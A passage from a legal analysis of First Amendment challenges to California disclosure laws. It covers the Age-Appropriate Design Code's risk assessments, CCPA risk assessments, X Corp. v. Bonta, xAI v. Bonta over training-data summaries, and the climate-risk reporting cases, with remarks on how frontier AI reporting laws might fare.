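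The wording of the eight factors suggests a second way to read the footnote. In the text the Ninth Circuit quoted, six factors required a company to consider whether something about its service "could" harm children or lead them into harm. For the two factors the judges left open, the company had to consider whether and how its service does something, which it could answer by describing its product. The judges said they set these two apart because they don't concern content, but the two also come closer to requiring facts.

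A law requiring reports on a danger other than speech should be safe if content was the only problem with the DPIA, but it may not be if compelled opinion was also a problem. A report on whether a chemical plant might explode, for example, has nothing to do with content, but it is still a forecast. The factor on whether a service's algorithms could harm children would have tested whether compelled opinion was a problem, because it calls for a judgment about harm without mentioning content. The judges left it out of both their list of five content-related factors and the footnote.

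### What the judges compared the DPIA with

The CCPA rule the judges used for comparison applies to businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year. They must disclose how many people asked them to delete, correct or reveal personal information, and how many opted out of having it sold or shared. A company with decent records can produce these figures without forming an opinion.

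Goldman read the passage as suggesting that such disclosures might qualify for *Zauderer* review, and he complained that the judges had ignored the test's other preconditions. He has a point, because a figure can be factual and still be too burdensome to require.

A bigger weakness is that the judges were answering a warning about risk assessments, and a tally of deletion requests isn't a risk assessment. The CCPA does provide for risk assessments, in a section the judges cited alongside the metrics rule. Friel (2025), in *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments*, noted that the judges never discussed what that section requires. Friel, a privacy lawyer at Squire Patton Boggs, quoted the statute's instruction that businesses submit assessments "identifying and weighing the benefits" of using personal data against the risks to consumers. Such an assessment is much closer to the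 DPIA than a tally is.

The judges could not consult a final rule on these assessments because none existed yet. The California Privacy Protection Agency began the formal rulemaking in November 2024, three months after the decision. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's official rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Readers can now check whether the judges' distinction fits the assessments that California requires.

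### What the CCPA assessments require

A business has to complete an assessment before it starts using personal data in a way that the rules treat as a significant risk to privacy, such as selling or sharing the data or using it to train facial-recognition technology. In *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Francis and Gluck (2025) describe the core of the assessment as a balancing test, in which the business decides whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The rules list eight kinds of negative impact as examples, including discrimination, economic harm, damage to reputation and psychological harm.

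One of the regulators' examples shows how much judgment this takes. A company plans to use the income and spending that people enter in its budgeting app to show them advertisements for payday loans on other websites. The company might expect the advertisements to earn money and to help some users find credit quickly. It might also expect some users to borrow at rates they can't afford, and others to be distressed at seeing advertisements based on their money troubles on other websites. No formula converts these benefits and harms into a common unit, so two honest companies could reach opposite answers.

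So far this resembles the DPIA, with "psychological harm" in place of "material detriment". The important difference is in what the company must report. If the Attorney General or the privacy agency asks, the company must hand over a risk assessment report within 30 days. The report must cover the purpose of the advertising, the data involved, the minimum data needed, roughly how many people it affects, who will receive the data, the planned safeguards, and whether the company will go ahead. Francis and Gluck point out that the company must also identify the benefits and the negative impacts, but doesn't have to include either in the report.

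The yearly filing reveals even less. Earlier drafts would have made businesses submit abridged assessments, including why they needed to use the data and how they would protect people. Under the final rules, an executive reports how many assessments the business carried out and which categories of data they involved, and attests that the information is true. The first filings are due in April 2028. This requirement is about as factual as the rule on deletion requests, so the judges' comparison fits it well.

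Friel had recommended something similar. Writing about the draft rules, he argued that a factual summary of a company's data practices was fairly safe, but that a state demand to inspect its full analysis of risks and benefits could compel opinions on a controversial subject, "namely what constitutes privacy harms to consumers". He proposed requiring companies to report the facts but not to show the state their analysis. The California Privacy Protection Agency gave a more ordinary reason for its change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which says it stopped requiring companies to document benefits and negative impacts "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time." The phrase "at this time" suggests that the agency might bring the requirement back.

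The change removes much, but not all, of the compelled opinion. The report still includes safeguards meant to address the negative impacts, so an official who reads that the budgeting company will stop showing loan advertisements to people in arrears can guess what harm the company had in mind. A decision to go ahead implies that the company thought the benefits outweighed the negative impacts. Someone also has to judge what the "minimum" necessary data is.

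A law that requires a company to consider a danger, but not to write down its reasoning, compels very little speech. A state could defend it as a rule about how to run a business, like a requirement that a pilot check the fuel before takeoff. But officials can't easily tell whether the company complied. To get proof, the state has to require a document, and the more of the company's reasoning the document must show, the more the law resembles the DPIA requirement.

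### Whether the CCPA assessments would survive

A business challenging the assessments could use the 2024 ruling's objection to compelled opinion, but it would have more trouble using its objection to censorship. A budgeting company, for example, has to consider what it does with people's financial records, but doesn't have to decide what anyone should be allowed to read.

The two laws still overlap on advertising. The judges counted the DPIA's targeted advertising factor among the five that concerned harmful content. If the budgeting company concludes that payday loan advertisements do more harm than good and withdraws them, it has restricted speech because of a state-ordered assessment. But a loan advertisement is plainly commercial speech, so a court would have a good reason to apply intermediate scrutiny. It had no such reason for videos about eating disorders.

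California's conduct defense may be weaker than it was under the draft rules. According to Goodwin's *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, the agency dropped a proposed ban on using data where the risks outweigh the benefits and kept the restriction of such uses only as a stated goal. With the ban, the assessment would have helped enforce a rule about what companies do with data, somewhat as a restaurant's temperature log helps enforce refrigeration rules. Without it, the state has a weaker argument that the assessment is incidental to regulating conduct. The change made the scheme less coercive, which eases the censorship concern, but it also cut the link to conduct that a state needs to avoid heightened scrutiny entirely.

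Friel thought assessments like these might avoid strict scrutiny but still run into difficulty. He compared two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2014, it upheld a rule that meat labels state the country of origin. In 2015, it struck down a requirement that companies disclose whether their products contained minerals linked to the conflict in Congo. A meat label states a fact and lets shoppers draw their own conclusions, whereas the court thought the minerals disclosure made a company confess moral responsibility for the conflict. The court also confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labeling, which would exclude a report sent to a regulator.

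The comparison is useful but somewhat unfavorable to the state, because the minerals disclosure was public and carried a stigma, while a CCPA report goes to officials and describes the company's own operations. Friel's other concern, about evidence, seems stronger. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state can't rely on "speculation or conjecture" and has to show that its rule will relieve a real harm to a material degree. California would need to show that writing these reports leads companies to treat personal data better. Even the lenient test has limits. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit rejected San Francisco's health warnings on soda advertisements because they had to fill a fifth of the space and smaller ones would have worked.

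By Friel's count, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws required assessments of high-risk data practices. In its 2024 opinion, the court said only that its ruling does not "necessarily" threaten them.

### Counting young users

Even a requirement to disclose plain numbers can be blocked under the First Amendment. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) required platforms to disclose usage metrics, such as how many minors use them, and a federal district judge enjoined that requirement as compelled speech. The number of minors on a platform is as factual as the number of people who asked it to delete their data, so the injunction is in tension with the appeal judges' description of the CCPA metrics.

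The two are not strictly inconsistent, because the appeal judges never held that the CCPA metrics rule was valid. They said only that it differed from the DPIA, and that difference affects which test applies but doesn't settle whether a law passes it. The state still has to explain why it needs the figure. The CCPA figures help show whether companies respond to requests that people have a legal right to make. A bare total of young users doesn't show whether a company has obeyed any rule. A legislature that wants numbers from companies would therefore be wise to connect each one to a duty it helps enforce, rather than assume that numerical disclosures are exempt from the First Amendment.

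### How other states rewrote the duty

States that followed California in passing children's design codes have handled the risk assessment in different ways. Maryland's 2024 code requires one but omits the factor on harmful content. Its assessment is tied to children's "best interests" and to kinds of harm such as physical and financial injury. NetChoice sued over that law in 2025. Vermont and Nebraska passed codes in 2025 without a comparable assessment.

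Maryland's version is less vulnerable to the censorship objection than California's was, because a company can look for a risk of financial injury without sorting videos into good and bad. The objection to compelled opinion is harder to meet, because the company still has to predict harm and decide what is best for children. Dropping the assessment avoids both objections, but the state would then lose a way to make companies examine a product before children use it.

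### The March 2026 ruling

The phrase "best interests" weakened California's case when the Design Code returned to the same three appeal judges. Judge Freeman had again blocked the whole Act, this time mainly because of how it defined the businesses it covered. She reasoned that a company could not tell whether children were likely to use its service without evaluating the service's content, so the definition regulated speech and undermined every duty that depended on it.

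On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected that theory. Under the definition, any one of six indicators was enough to bring a business within the Act. Some, such as cartoons or celebrities popular with children, might require examining content. Others depended only on how many children used the service, which a company could learn from its audience data. California had pointed out that children might use Lyft, Ticketmaster, Venmo or the mathematics program Mathematica, and NetChoice had no real answer.

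The judges contrasted the Act's coverage definition with the DPIA duty, which affected every business in the same way and stayed blocked. To defeat the whole Act through its definition, NetChoice needed evidence about the full range of covered businesses, but it had concentrated on companies that publish content. The judges repeated an earlier panel's concession in the SB 976 case that collecting such evidence might be "daunting, if not impossible". But they thought NetChoice had to accept that burden because it had chosen to bring a facial challenge.

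For the time being, the injunction also did not cover the duty to estimate users' ages. Companies could avoid that duty by giving every user the protections meant for children, and the Act did not explicitly require them to restrict content once they knew a user's age. But the judges were concerned that the Act tied the accuracy of the estimate to risks from "data management practices", a phrase that also appeared in the DPIA provisions. If the phrase had the same meaning in both places, a company might have to consider harmful content to decide how accurately to estimate ages. The judges sent that question back to Freeman.

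NetChoice did better against the limits on using children's data and the ban on dark patterns. The judges kept both blocked because they found the provisions too vague, not because the provisions compelled or restricted speech. Terms such as "material detriment" and "well-being" might clearly cover using a child's data to recommend tobacco, but the judges thought companies could not tell whether they covered sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. Since the provisions referred to harm to "a child", a service with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction. The family-law standard of a child's "best interests" did not make the provisions clear enough, because a custody judge applies it to one child using a detailed record, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

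### What a challenger to an AI law can take from it

The two rulings together suggest that a company or trade association suing over a frontier AI law should challenge the reporting duty rather than the definition of who is covered. If a statute selects developers by computing power or revenue, coverage does not depend on the content of anyone's speech, so a challenge to the definition would be even weaker than NetChoice's. But if every covered developer has to write the same kind of risk report, a court can consider that duty for all of them at once, as happened with the DPIA.

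The evidence would also be easier to gather, because a frontier AI statute covers a small number of companies doing broadly similar work, and a challenger could plausibly describe all of them. The Design Code potentially reached a ride-hailing app and a chess game as well as Instagram. The challenger could still lose, because the same uniformity lets a state defend the duty with one argument. If a state can require one developer to report on the danger of its model helping someone build a weapon, it can probably require the same of most others.

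Duties to test a model or follow safety procedures are harder to challenge on their face, since many of their applications may burden no speech. The age-estimation dispute suggests that if a law requires safeguards "appropriate" to the risks a developer identifies in its report, a challenger can argue that the safeguards can't be separated from the report. A legislature can weaken that argument by defining the safety duty without reference to the report, so that the duty still makes sense if a court blocks the reporting requirement.

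A developer could instead challenge a statute as vague. The judges upheld the part of the injunction based on vagueness without requiring a catalog of everything the provisions covered. The strength of such a challenge depends on the drafting. Frontier AI statutes define catastrophic risk by mass casualties or very large damage, which gives a developer far more guidance than "well-being" gave a website. Vagueness arguments are therefore more likely to concern how probable a disaster has to be, or how much a developer has to do about it, than what counts as one.

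A developer could also bring an as-applied challenge, which concerns only its own report. NetChoice gave its as-applied claims one sentence in its request for the second injunction, and Freeman rejected them. When a law covers thousands of websites, a trade association has a clear reason to prefer a ruling that protects all its members. That reason is weaker when a law covers only a few companies, because a decision that one developer need not write its report would give the others a strong precedent for challenging their own reports.

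## Content-moderation reports and training-data summaries: X Corp. v. Bonta and xAI v. Bonta

Two of Elon Musk's companies have sued over California disclosure laws in their own names rather than through a trade association. X Corp., which owns the social network X, won a Ninth Circuit ruling in 2024 against a law on content-moderation reports (AB 587). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, lost an initial ruling in its case against a law on AI training data (AB 2013) in March 2026 and appealed. Neither law dictates which posts a company must remove or which data it must use, so the conduct defense was of little use to California. Both disputes have been about which First Amendment test applies.

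### What AB 587 asked for

California enacted AB 587 in September 2022 for social media companies with gross annual revenue of at least $100 million. The law required each company to post its terms of service publicly and send the Attorney General a report on those terms twice a year. *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the appeals court's opinion, available on FindLaw, quotes the main provision in full.

In the report, the company had to provide a copy of its current terms, state whether they defined certain kinds of content, and give any definitions. The kinds originally listed were hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances. The company also had to describe how it moderated posts, including any existing policies meant to address the listed content,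 how its automated systems enforced the rules, and how it responded to user reports.

For content it had flagged as belonging to a listed category, the company also had to report how many items it flagged, how many it acted on, how often people viewed and shared them, and how many of its decisions it reversed on appeal. It had to break these figures down by category, by medium, and by whether an employee, a user or software had flagged the item. A material omission or misstatement could cost up to $15,000 per violation per day.

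AB 587 was milder than the DPIA duty because it did not require companies to predict harm or to act on what they reported. It did not require them to have a policy either, so a platform with no rule on misinformation could report that it had none.

### Why the trial judge chose the lenient test

X sued in September 2023, and that December a federal district judge refused to block the law. The judge admitted that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no particular economic motive for writing them, so they did not fit easily into commercial speech. But the judge followed two federal appeals courts that had applied *Zauderer* to the disclosure rules in the Texas and Florida social media laws.

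California then won easily. The judge thought the reports were purely factual because a company only had to identify policies it already had. The judge also thought they were uncontroversial, since a fact about a company's rules doesn't become controversial just because the rules deal with a controversial subject. When X complained about the burden, the judge replied that *Zauderer* concerns burdens on speech as well as logistics and cost. Consumers could use the reports to decide where to get their news.

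### "Transparency into what?"

The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024, a month after the DPIA ruling, in another opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Smith asked "transparency into what?" in response to California's description of AB 587 as only a transparency measure about a product.

Smith answered that the reports showed the company's opinions, because a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". Earlier panels had treated some speech that did not propose a transaction, such as product warnings and contract negotiations, as commercial because it told people the terms of an actual or possible deal. Smith accepted that a platform's existing rules might fit that description, but he thought the reports went further by conveying whether the company believed that certain kinds of speech should be defined and prohibited.

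Suppose a platform's rules ban "dehumanizing language" and never mention hate speech, racism or harassment. The company can easily report that its terms don't define those categories, but it also has to say whether it has a policy "intended to address" them. If it lists the ban under racism, it is characterizing the posts it removes, and perhaps the people who wrote them. If it doesn't, it appears to have no policy on racism. Smith's description fits this platform better than the trial judge's does. The trial judge's description seems right for a platform whose rules already define hate speech under that heading, because the company would be copying its own words.

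Smith wrote that it was "immaterial or at least non-dispositive" that a company had to speak only if it already had a policy, and that putting a belief into a moderation policy does not make it commercial speech. One of his examples was whether a company treats posts about election fraud as misinformation. Such beliefs are opinions, but AB 587 required companies to report definitions and totals, and a reader could only sometimes work out from them how a company would treat a particular post.

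Another of his arguments has since become important for xAI. The trial judge had suggested that speech might be commercial if it could help consumers decide whether to use a platform. Smith imagined a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some people would want to know this before signing up, but he thought it obvious that such a law would not compel only commercial speech.

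After deciding that the reports were not commercial speech, the judges applied strict scrutiny because California did not dispute that AB 587 regulated speech based on its content. California also did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny, so the opinion is a poor guide to how a reporting law would fare under that test if a state defended it properly.

The X Corp. decision helps answer a question left open by the DPIA case, where the judges gave two reasons for strict scrutiny without saying whether either was enough alone. AB 587 compelled opinions but did not order anyone to restrict speech. Communications Litigation Today's *Calif. Social Media Transparency Law ‘Fails Constitutional Muster,’ Says X’s Reply* (2024) reports that X came close to a censorship argument, telling the judges that the law was meant to put public pressure on platforms to remove "awful but lawful"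 speech. Smith considered the likely backlash but said that state officials' intentions were irrelevant to the analysis. In the Ninth Circuit, a duty to give opinions on a contested subject can therefore probably trigger strict scrutiny even if the company never has to act on those opinions.

### What the state could still have asked for

The judges did not rule on much of AB 587. X had not appealed over the duty to post terms of service. The judges sent the rest of the statute back to the trial judge without deciding whether the state could require the report to include a copy of those terms, a list of changes, or an account of how the company's automated systems and complaints process worked. None of these provisions mentioned the listed categories. Together with the judges' remark that existing policies "may be commercial speech", this suggests, but does not establish, that a state can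 probably make a platform show its rules to the public.

They also offered two less restrictive alternatives. A company could disclose a sample of the posts it had removed, without explaining why, or disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech, without having to define them. They added in a footnote that they were not saying either alternative would be valid.

The second alternative is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Someone has to name the categories, and if the state does, a platform that bans dehumanizing language must again decide whether that means it moderates racism. Perhaps Smith thought a yes-or-no answer reveals less of a company's outlook than a definition does. It does, but the problem is then one of degree, and a legislature cannot tell from the opinion how much detail would be too much.

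The judges distinguished the Texas and Florida laws on similar grounds. Both laws required platforms to disclose how they moderated content, and Texas also required high-level statistics, but neither law singled out any topics. A California law written the same way would be considerably safer than AB 587, at least while the Ninth Circuit accepts that distinction.

### What AB 2013 asks AI developers to post

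AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system available to Californians to post on its website a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system. The law contains no list of disfavored subjects. Judge Jesus Bernal's order sets out the twelve topics the summary must cover, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes long passages of the order.

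Most of the topics are descriptive. A developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the types and approximate number of data points, when it collected and first used the data, and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also say whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether it used synthetic data. Two topics concern purposes. The developer must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned or modified them.

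According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law applies to free systems, covers releases as far back as January 1, 2022, and has no threshold for company size. It exempts some systems, such as those used only for security or for operating aircraft. It contains no penalties, but according to a legislative analysis, the state was expected to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

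Companies have so far complied by describing their data in general terms. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. An illustrator would learn very little from this about whether a model trained on her drawings.

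xAI filed suit on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty began. Its January motion for an injunction, described in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026), said that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled speech on the basis of content and viewpoint, so that strict scrutiny applied. It also argued that the law was too vague. xAI challenged AB 2013 only as applied to itself.

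### Judge Bernal's order of March 4, 2026

Bernal first asked whether the summaries were commercial speech. He relied on Ninth Circuit decisions that treat a compelled disclosure as commercial if it informs the parties to an "actual or potential" transaction about that transaction. Someone choosing between AI models is a party to a potential transaction, and the summaries describe what went into each model. Bernal gave the example of a person who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data so she can judge whether the model is reliable enough for her purposes, and he saw nothing political in that.

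xAI had argued that the law did have a political purpose, which was to expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so to influence what its models say. Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that it appeared nowhere in the statute. Some consumers might use the summaries to avoid models that they suspected of political bias. But he regarded that as one of many uses, and one that consumers were entitled to make.

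He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting than earlier cases in which the Court had chosen *Central Hudson*. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*'s intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that xAI had asked for *Zauderer* review, although its motion had called for strict scrutiny.

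On the state's interest, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less certain about tailoring, because evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the law demands more than transparency requires. He also recognized that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest, but said the litigation might reveal that California had others. He refused the injunction because xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not that it was likely to prevail. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law follows the words "high-level summary" with a fairly precise list.

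This reasoning is weakest on the burden of proof. Under *Central Hudson*, the state bears that burden. Bernal stated the rule but then counted the undeveloped record against xAI. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI made this point on appeal, arguing that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might later show. This seems a stronger argument than xAI's claim to strict scrutiny, because here xAI accepts the test Bernal chose and asks only that the state meet it.

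### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, and the duty to post summaries remains in force.

That question exposes a difficulty in Bernal's definition of commercial speech. Nearly any fact about a company could affect somebody's choice of product, including its managers' politics, which was Smith's example in the X case. If helping buyers choose were enough, a disclosure of those politics would wrongly count as commercial speech. California therefore needs a limit, and the best one available comes from *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon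 law on drug prices. The panel described the compelled speech as "product-specific economic information" with "no independent expressive meaning". A manager's party membership fits neither part of that description, while the dates on which a developer collected its data seem to fit both.

xAI's arguments on this issue are set out, and answered one by one, in a brief supporting California by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, and 28 scholars and civil society groups. xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The brief replies that the Supreme Court says commercial speech is "usually" defined in that way, a word xAI left out of its quotation. xAI also says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The brief answers that a drug company has no wish to list side effects either, and courts still treat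 such disclosures as commercial.

xAI also relies on the X precedent, comparing AB 2013 with AB 587 and pointing to the two topics about purposes, which require reasons as well as facts. The nonprofit argues in its brief that there is no controversy about why developers clean data or what their systems are for. That is right for most systems, but less obviously so if a developer removes material it considers hateful or false, since an honest account of the purpose could then reveal the same kind of opinion that Smith protected. The developer might avoid the problem with a high-level summary that mentions only that it filtered for quality and safety.

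According to Popular AI, California argues that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. The mention of bias is slightly awkward after Bernal dismissed xAI's claim that the law was about bias, though helping readers look for bias is different from requiring a company to admit to it. The state also says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

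The level of detail is a problem for both sides. The more general a summary is allowed to be, the easier it is for California to argue that the law imposes little burden, but the harder it is to show that consumers benefit. xAI argues that the same information has little value to consumers and great value to competitors. Both claims can be true, because an engineer at a rival company can learn more from a list of datasets than a person choosing a chatbot can. But a summary like OpenAI's probably wouldn't help either of them much.

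The other briefs for California mostly focus on the benefits to the public. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and other AI groups and researchers argued that nobody can assess a model properly without basic information about its training data, which may conceal personal information, illegal material or the answers to the tests used to evaluate the model (summarized in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported the state. It argued for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Its support matters because it rests on a First Amendment theory that listeners can make better decisions with more information. That theory is persuasive for accurate facts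 about products, but it would not obviously have saved AB 587, under which the accuracy of an answer could depend on how extremism is defined.

### Whether *Zauderer* reaches beyond deceptive advertising

If the summaries are commercial speech, the next dispute is over *Zauderer*. xAI wants to confine *Zauderer*'s lenient test to laws that correct misleading advertising, because it says the Supreme Court has used the test that way. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position and distinguish it from two others that courts have taken. Under the broad view, *Zauderer* governs compelled commercial disclosures generally, while *Central Hudson* governs restrictions on commercial speech. Under the middle view, *Zauderer* is an exception, and a disclosure that doesn't qualify for it can still survive under *Central Hudson*.

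Ninth Circuit precedent is against xAI on this point. In the 2019 case on mobile phone warnings, the court held that *Zauderer* applies even when a law isn't meant to prevent deception. A larger panel had taken the same position earlier that year in the case on San Francisco's soda warnings. The nonprofit adds in its brief that the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* in *Moody* when it told lower courts how to examine platforms' disclosure duties, which did not concern misleading advertisements. That is some evidence of a broader reading, though the justices were sending the cases back and did not decide how far the test extends.

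Bernal's choice of *Central Hudson* is therefore hard to defend as an application of circuit law. He may have been anticipating what the Supreme Court will do, or he may have thought that a training-data summary is too unlike a label or a shop notice. The second reason is a separate and better objection. In both the phone and the soda cases, the message was meant to reach customers near the point of sale or in an advertisement. A summary on a developer's website is further removed from those settings, and a report filed with an official is further still.

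Winning this argument would not by itself get xAI strict scrutiny, because the judges would also have to hold that the summaries are not commercial speech. If the summaries are commercial speech and *Zauderer* doesn't apply, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, as Bernal did. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, whereas a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. "Nearly any" may be too strong, since product warnings have their own long line of precedent. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also thought xAI's arguments would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose reporting duties on frontier developers.

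The judges could decide much less than that, affirming only because xAI's evidence was inadequate and leaving the choice between the tests for later.

### Facts and judgments

To explain the recent cases, Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be more cautious about disclosures that imply a product is harmful or undercut the company's own message, and more willing to accept those that tell users how a product works without including the government's views or judgment. They stress that this is not a formal rule.

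The two California cases fit the suggestion fairly well. AB 587 made platforms report on bitterly disputed subjects in terms the state had chosen, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny. AB 2013 requires disclosure of what went into a product, and Bernal was willing to call those disclosures factual. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit also let California require companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions but blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

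The line is less clear than it first appears. The two courts in the X case read the same statute and disagreed about whether it required facts, so a legislature can't easily tell which side of the line its law is on. AB 2013 also requires more judgment than its wording suggests. Whether a dataset includes copyrighted material is partly a legal question, although the answer is nearly always yes for a large collection of web pages. Calling the summaries factual did not persuade Bernal to apply the lenient test or to rule confidently in California's favor.

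The Oregon drug case is a more serious problem for the theory. When a manufacturer raises a price by enough to trigger the law, Oregon requires "a narrative description and explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The company must give its own reasons on a subject most Americans have strong feelings about, and doing so can embarrass it. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the requirement. In the X case, by contrast, Smith had treated a platform's reasons for its policies as different in kind from the policies themselves.

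The two rulings are easier to reconcile if it matters what a company has to make a judgment about, as well as whether it has to make one. The drug company has to explain a business decision about a product it sells, while the platform has to reveal what it thinks of other people's political speech. On that reading, a state may be able to require some explanation and opinion, provided it is about the company's own product and doesn't require the company to take a position in a public argument. This helps California in the xAI case, because the developer's reasons for cleaning its data are mostly about business decisions on its own product.

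The Oregon ruling may not last. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review it, objecting that the panel applied only intermediate scrutiny and accepted correcting "information asymmetries" as a sufficient state interest. xAI filed a brief in support. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation who opposes the Oregon law, says the Court eventually hears roughly 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes such a request. If the Supreme Court reversed, California would lose its most useful recent precedent on what counts as commercial speech, though it would still have the phone and soda decisions.

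### Advice for legislators

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to AI products and how companies develop or use them, and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. A law that requires a developer to disclose where its training data came from should be easier to defend than one that requires it to assess whether the data are biased. They also warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that endangers better ones. For example, xAI now relies on the AB 587 ruling to challenge AB 2013.

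If California had followed this advice in 2022, AB 587 might have required each platform to publish its own rules and report how many posts it removed under each. The platform that bans dehumanizing language would have counted posts under that heading and reported nothing about racism. The statute would probably have had a good chance under *Zauderer*, but it would have been less useful. Without common categories, researchers couldn't easily compare one company's figures for dehumanizing language with another's for abuse, and a company could hide an embarrassing total by merging two rules. A state that gives up common categories to satisfy the First Amendment therefore loses some of the reason for requiring the reports.

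## Climate-risk reports: Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws on climate reporting. The court let the state collect figures on the greenhouse gases from companies' own operations. But it applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report on the financial risks of climate change, and held that the duty was probably unconstitutional. The DPIA and AB 587 both made companies write about what people say and see online, while the climate laws have nothing to do with online content. *Sanchez* therefore makes it harder for a state to read the DPIA and AB 587 rulings as decisions about online censorship and political argument, with little bearing on reports about other dangers.

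### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in October 2023, making California the first state to require such disclosures. The Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The Climate-Related Financial Risk Act (SB 261) has a threshold of $500 million. The judges estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

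SB 253 requires companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three groups, called scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, defines them. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls directly. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers the remaining emissions up and down its supply chain, from sources it neither owns nor directly controls.

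For a large frozen pizza maker, Scope 1 would include the gas its factory ovens burn and the diesel in its own trucks. Scope 2 would include the electricity for its cold stores. Scope 3 would range from the cows that supply the cheese to customers' ovens. Companies had to report the first two scopes from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027.

SB 261, by contrast, requires a company to publish a report every two years on its financial risks from climate change and what it is doing to reduce them, according to Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025). The pizza maker might have to discuss whether drought will raise the price of wheat, or whether a future tax on methane will raise the price of cheese. Legal Newsline reported that the challengers objected to having to guess what governments might do and how "hypothetical governmental responses" and customers'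 reactions could affect a company decades from now.

SB 261's penalties were small for companies with half a billion dollars in revenue. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers, puts the maximum at $50,000 a year. The Design Code's penalties, charged per child, could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies therefore had much less reason under SB 261 to write what they thought an official wanted to read. But SB 261 reports were public, unlike the confidential DPIAs, so a company's customers and critics could have held its report against it.

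### From the district court to the appeal

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. The First Amendment was the central issue on appeal. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright, a federal district judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law because he thought both regulated commercial speech.

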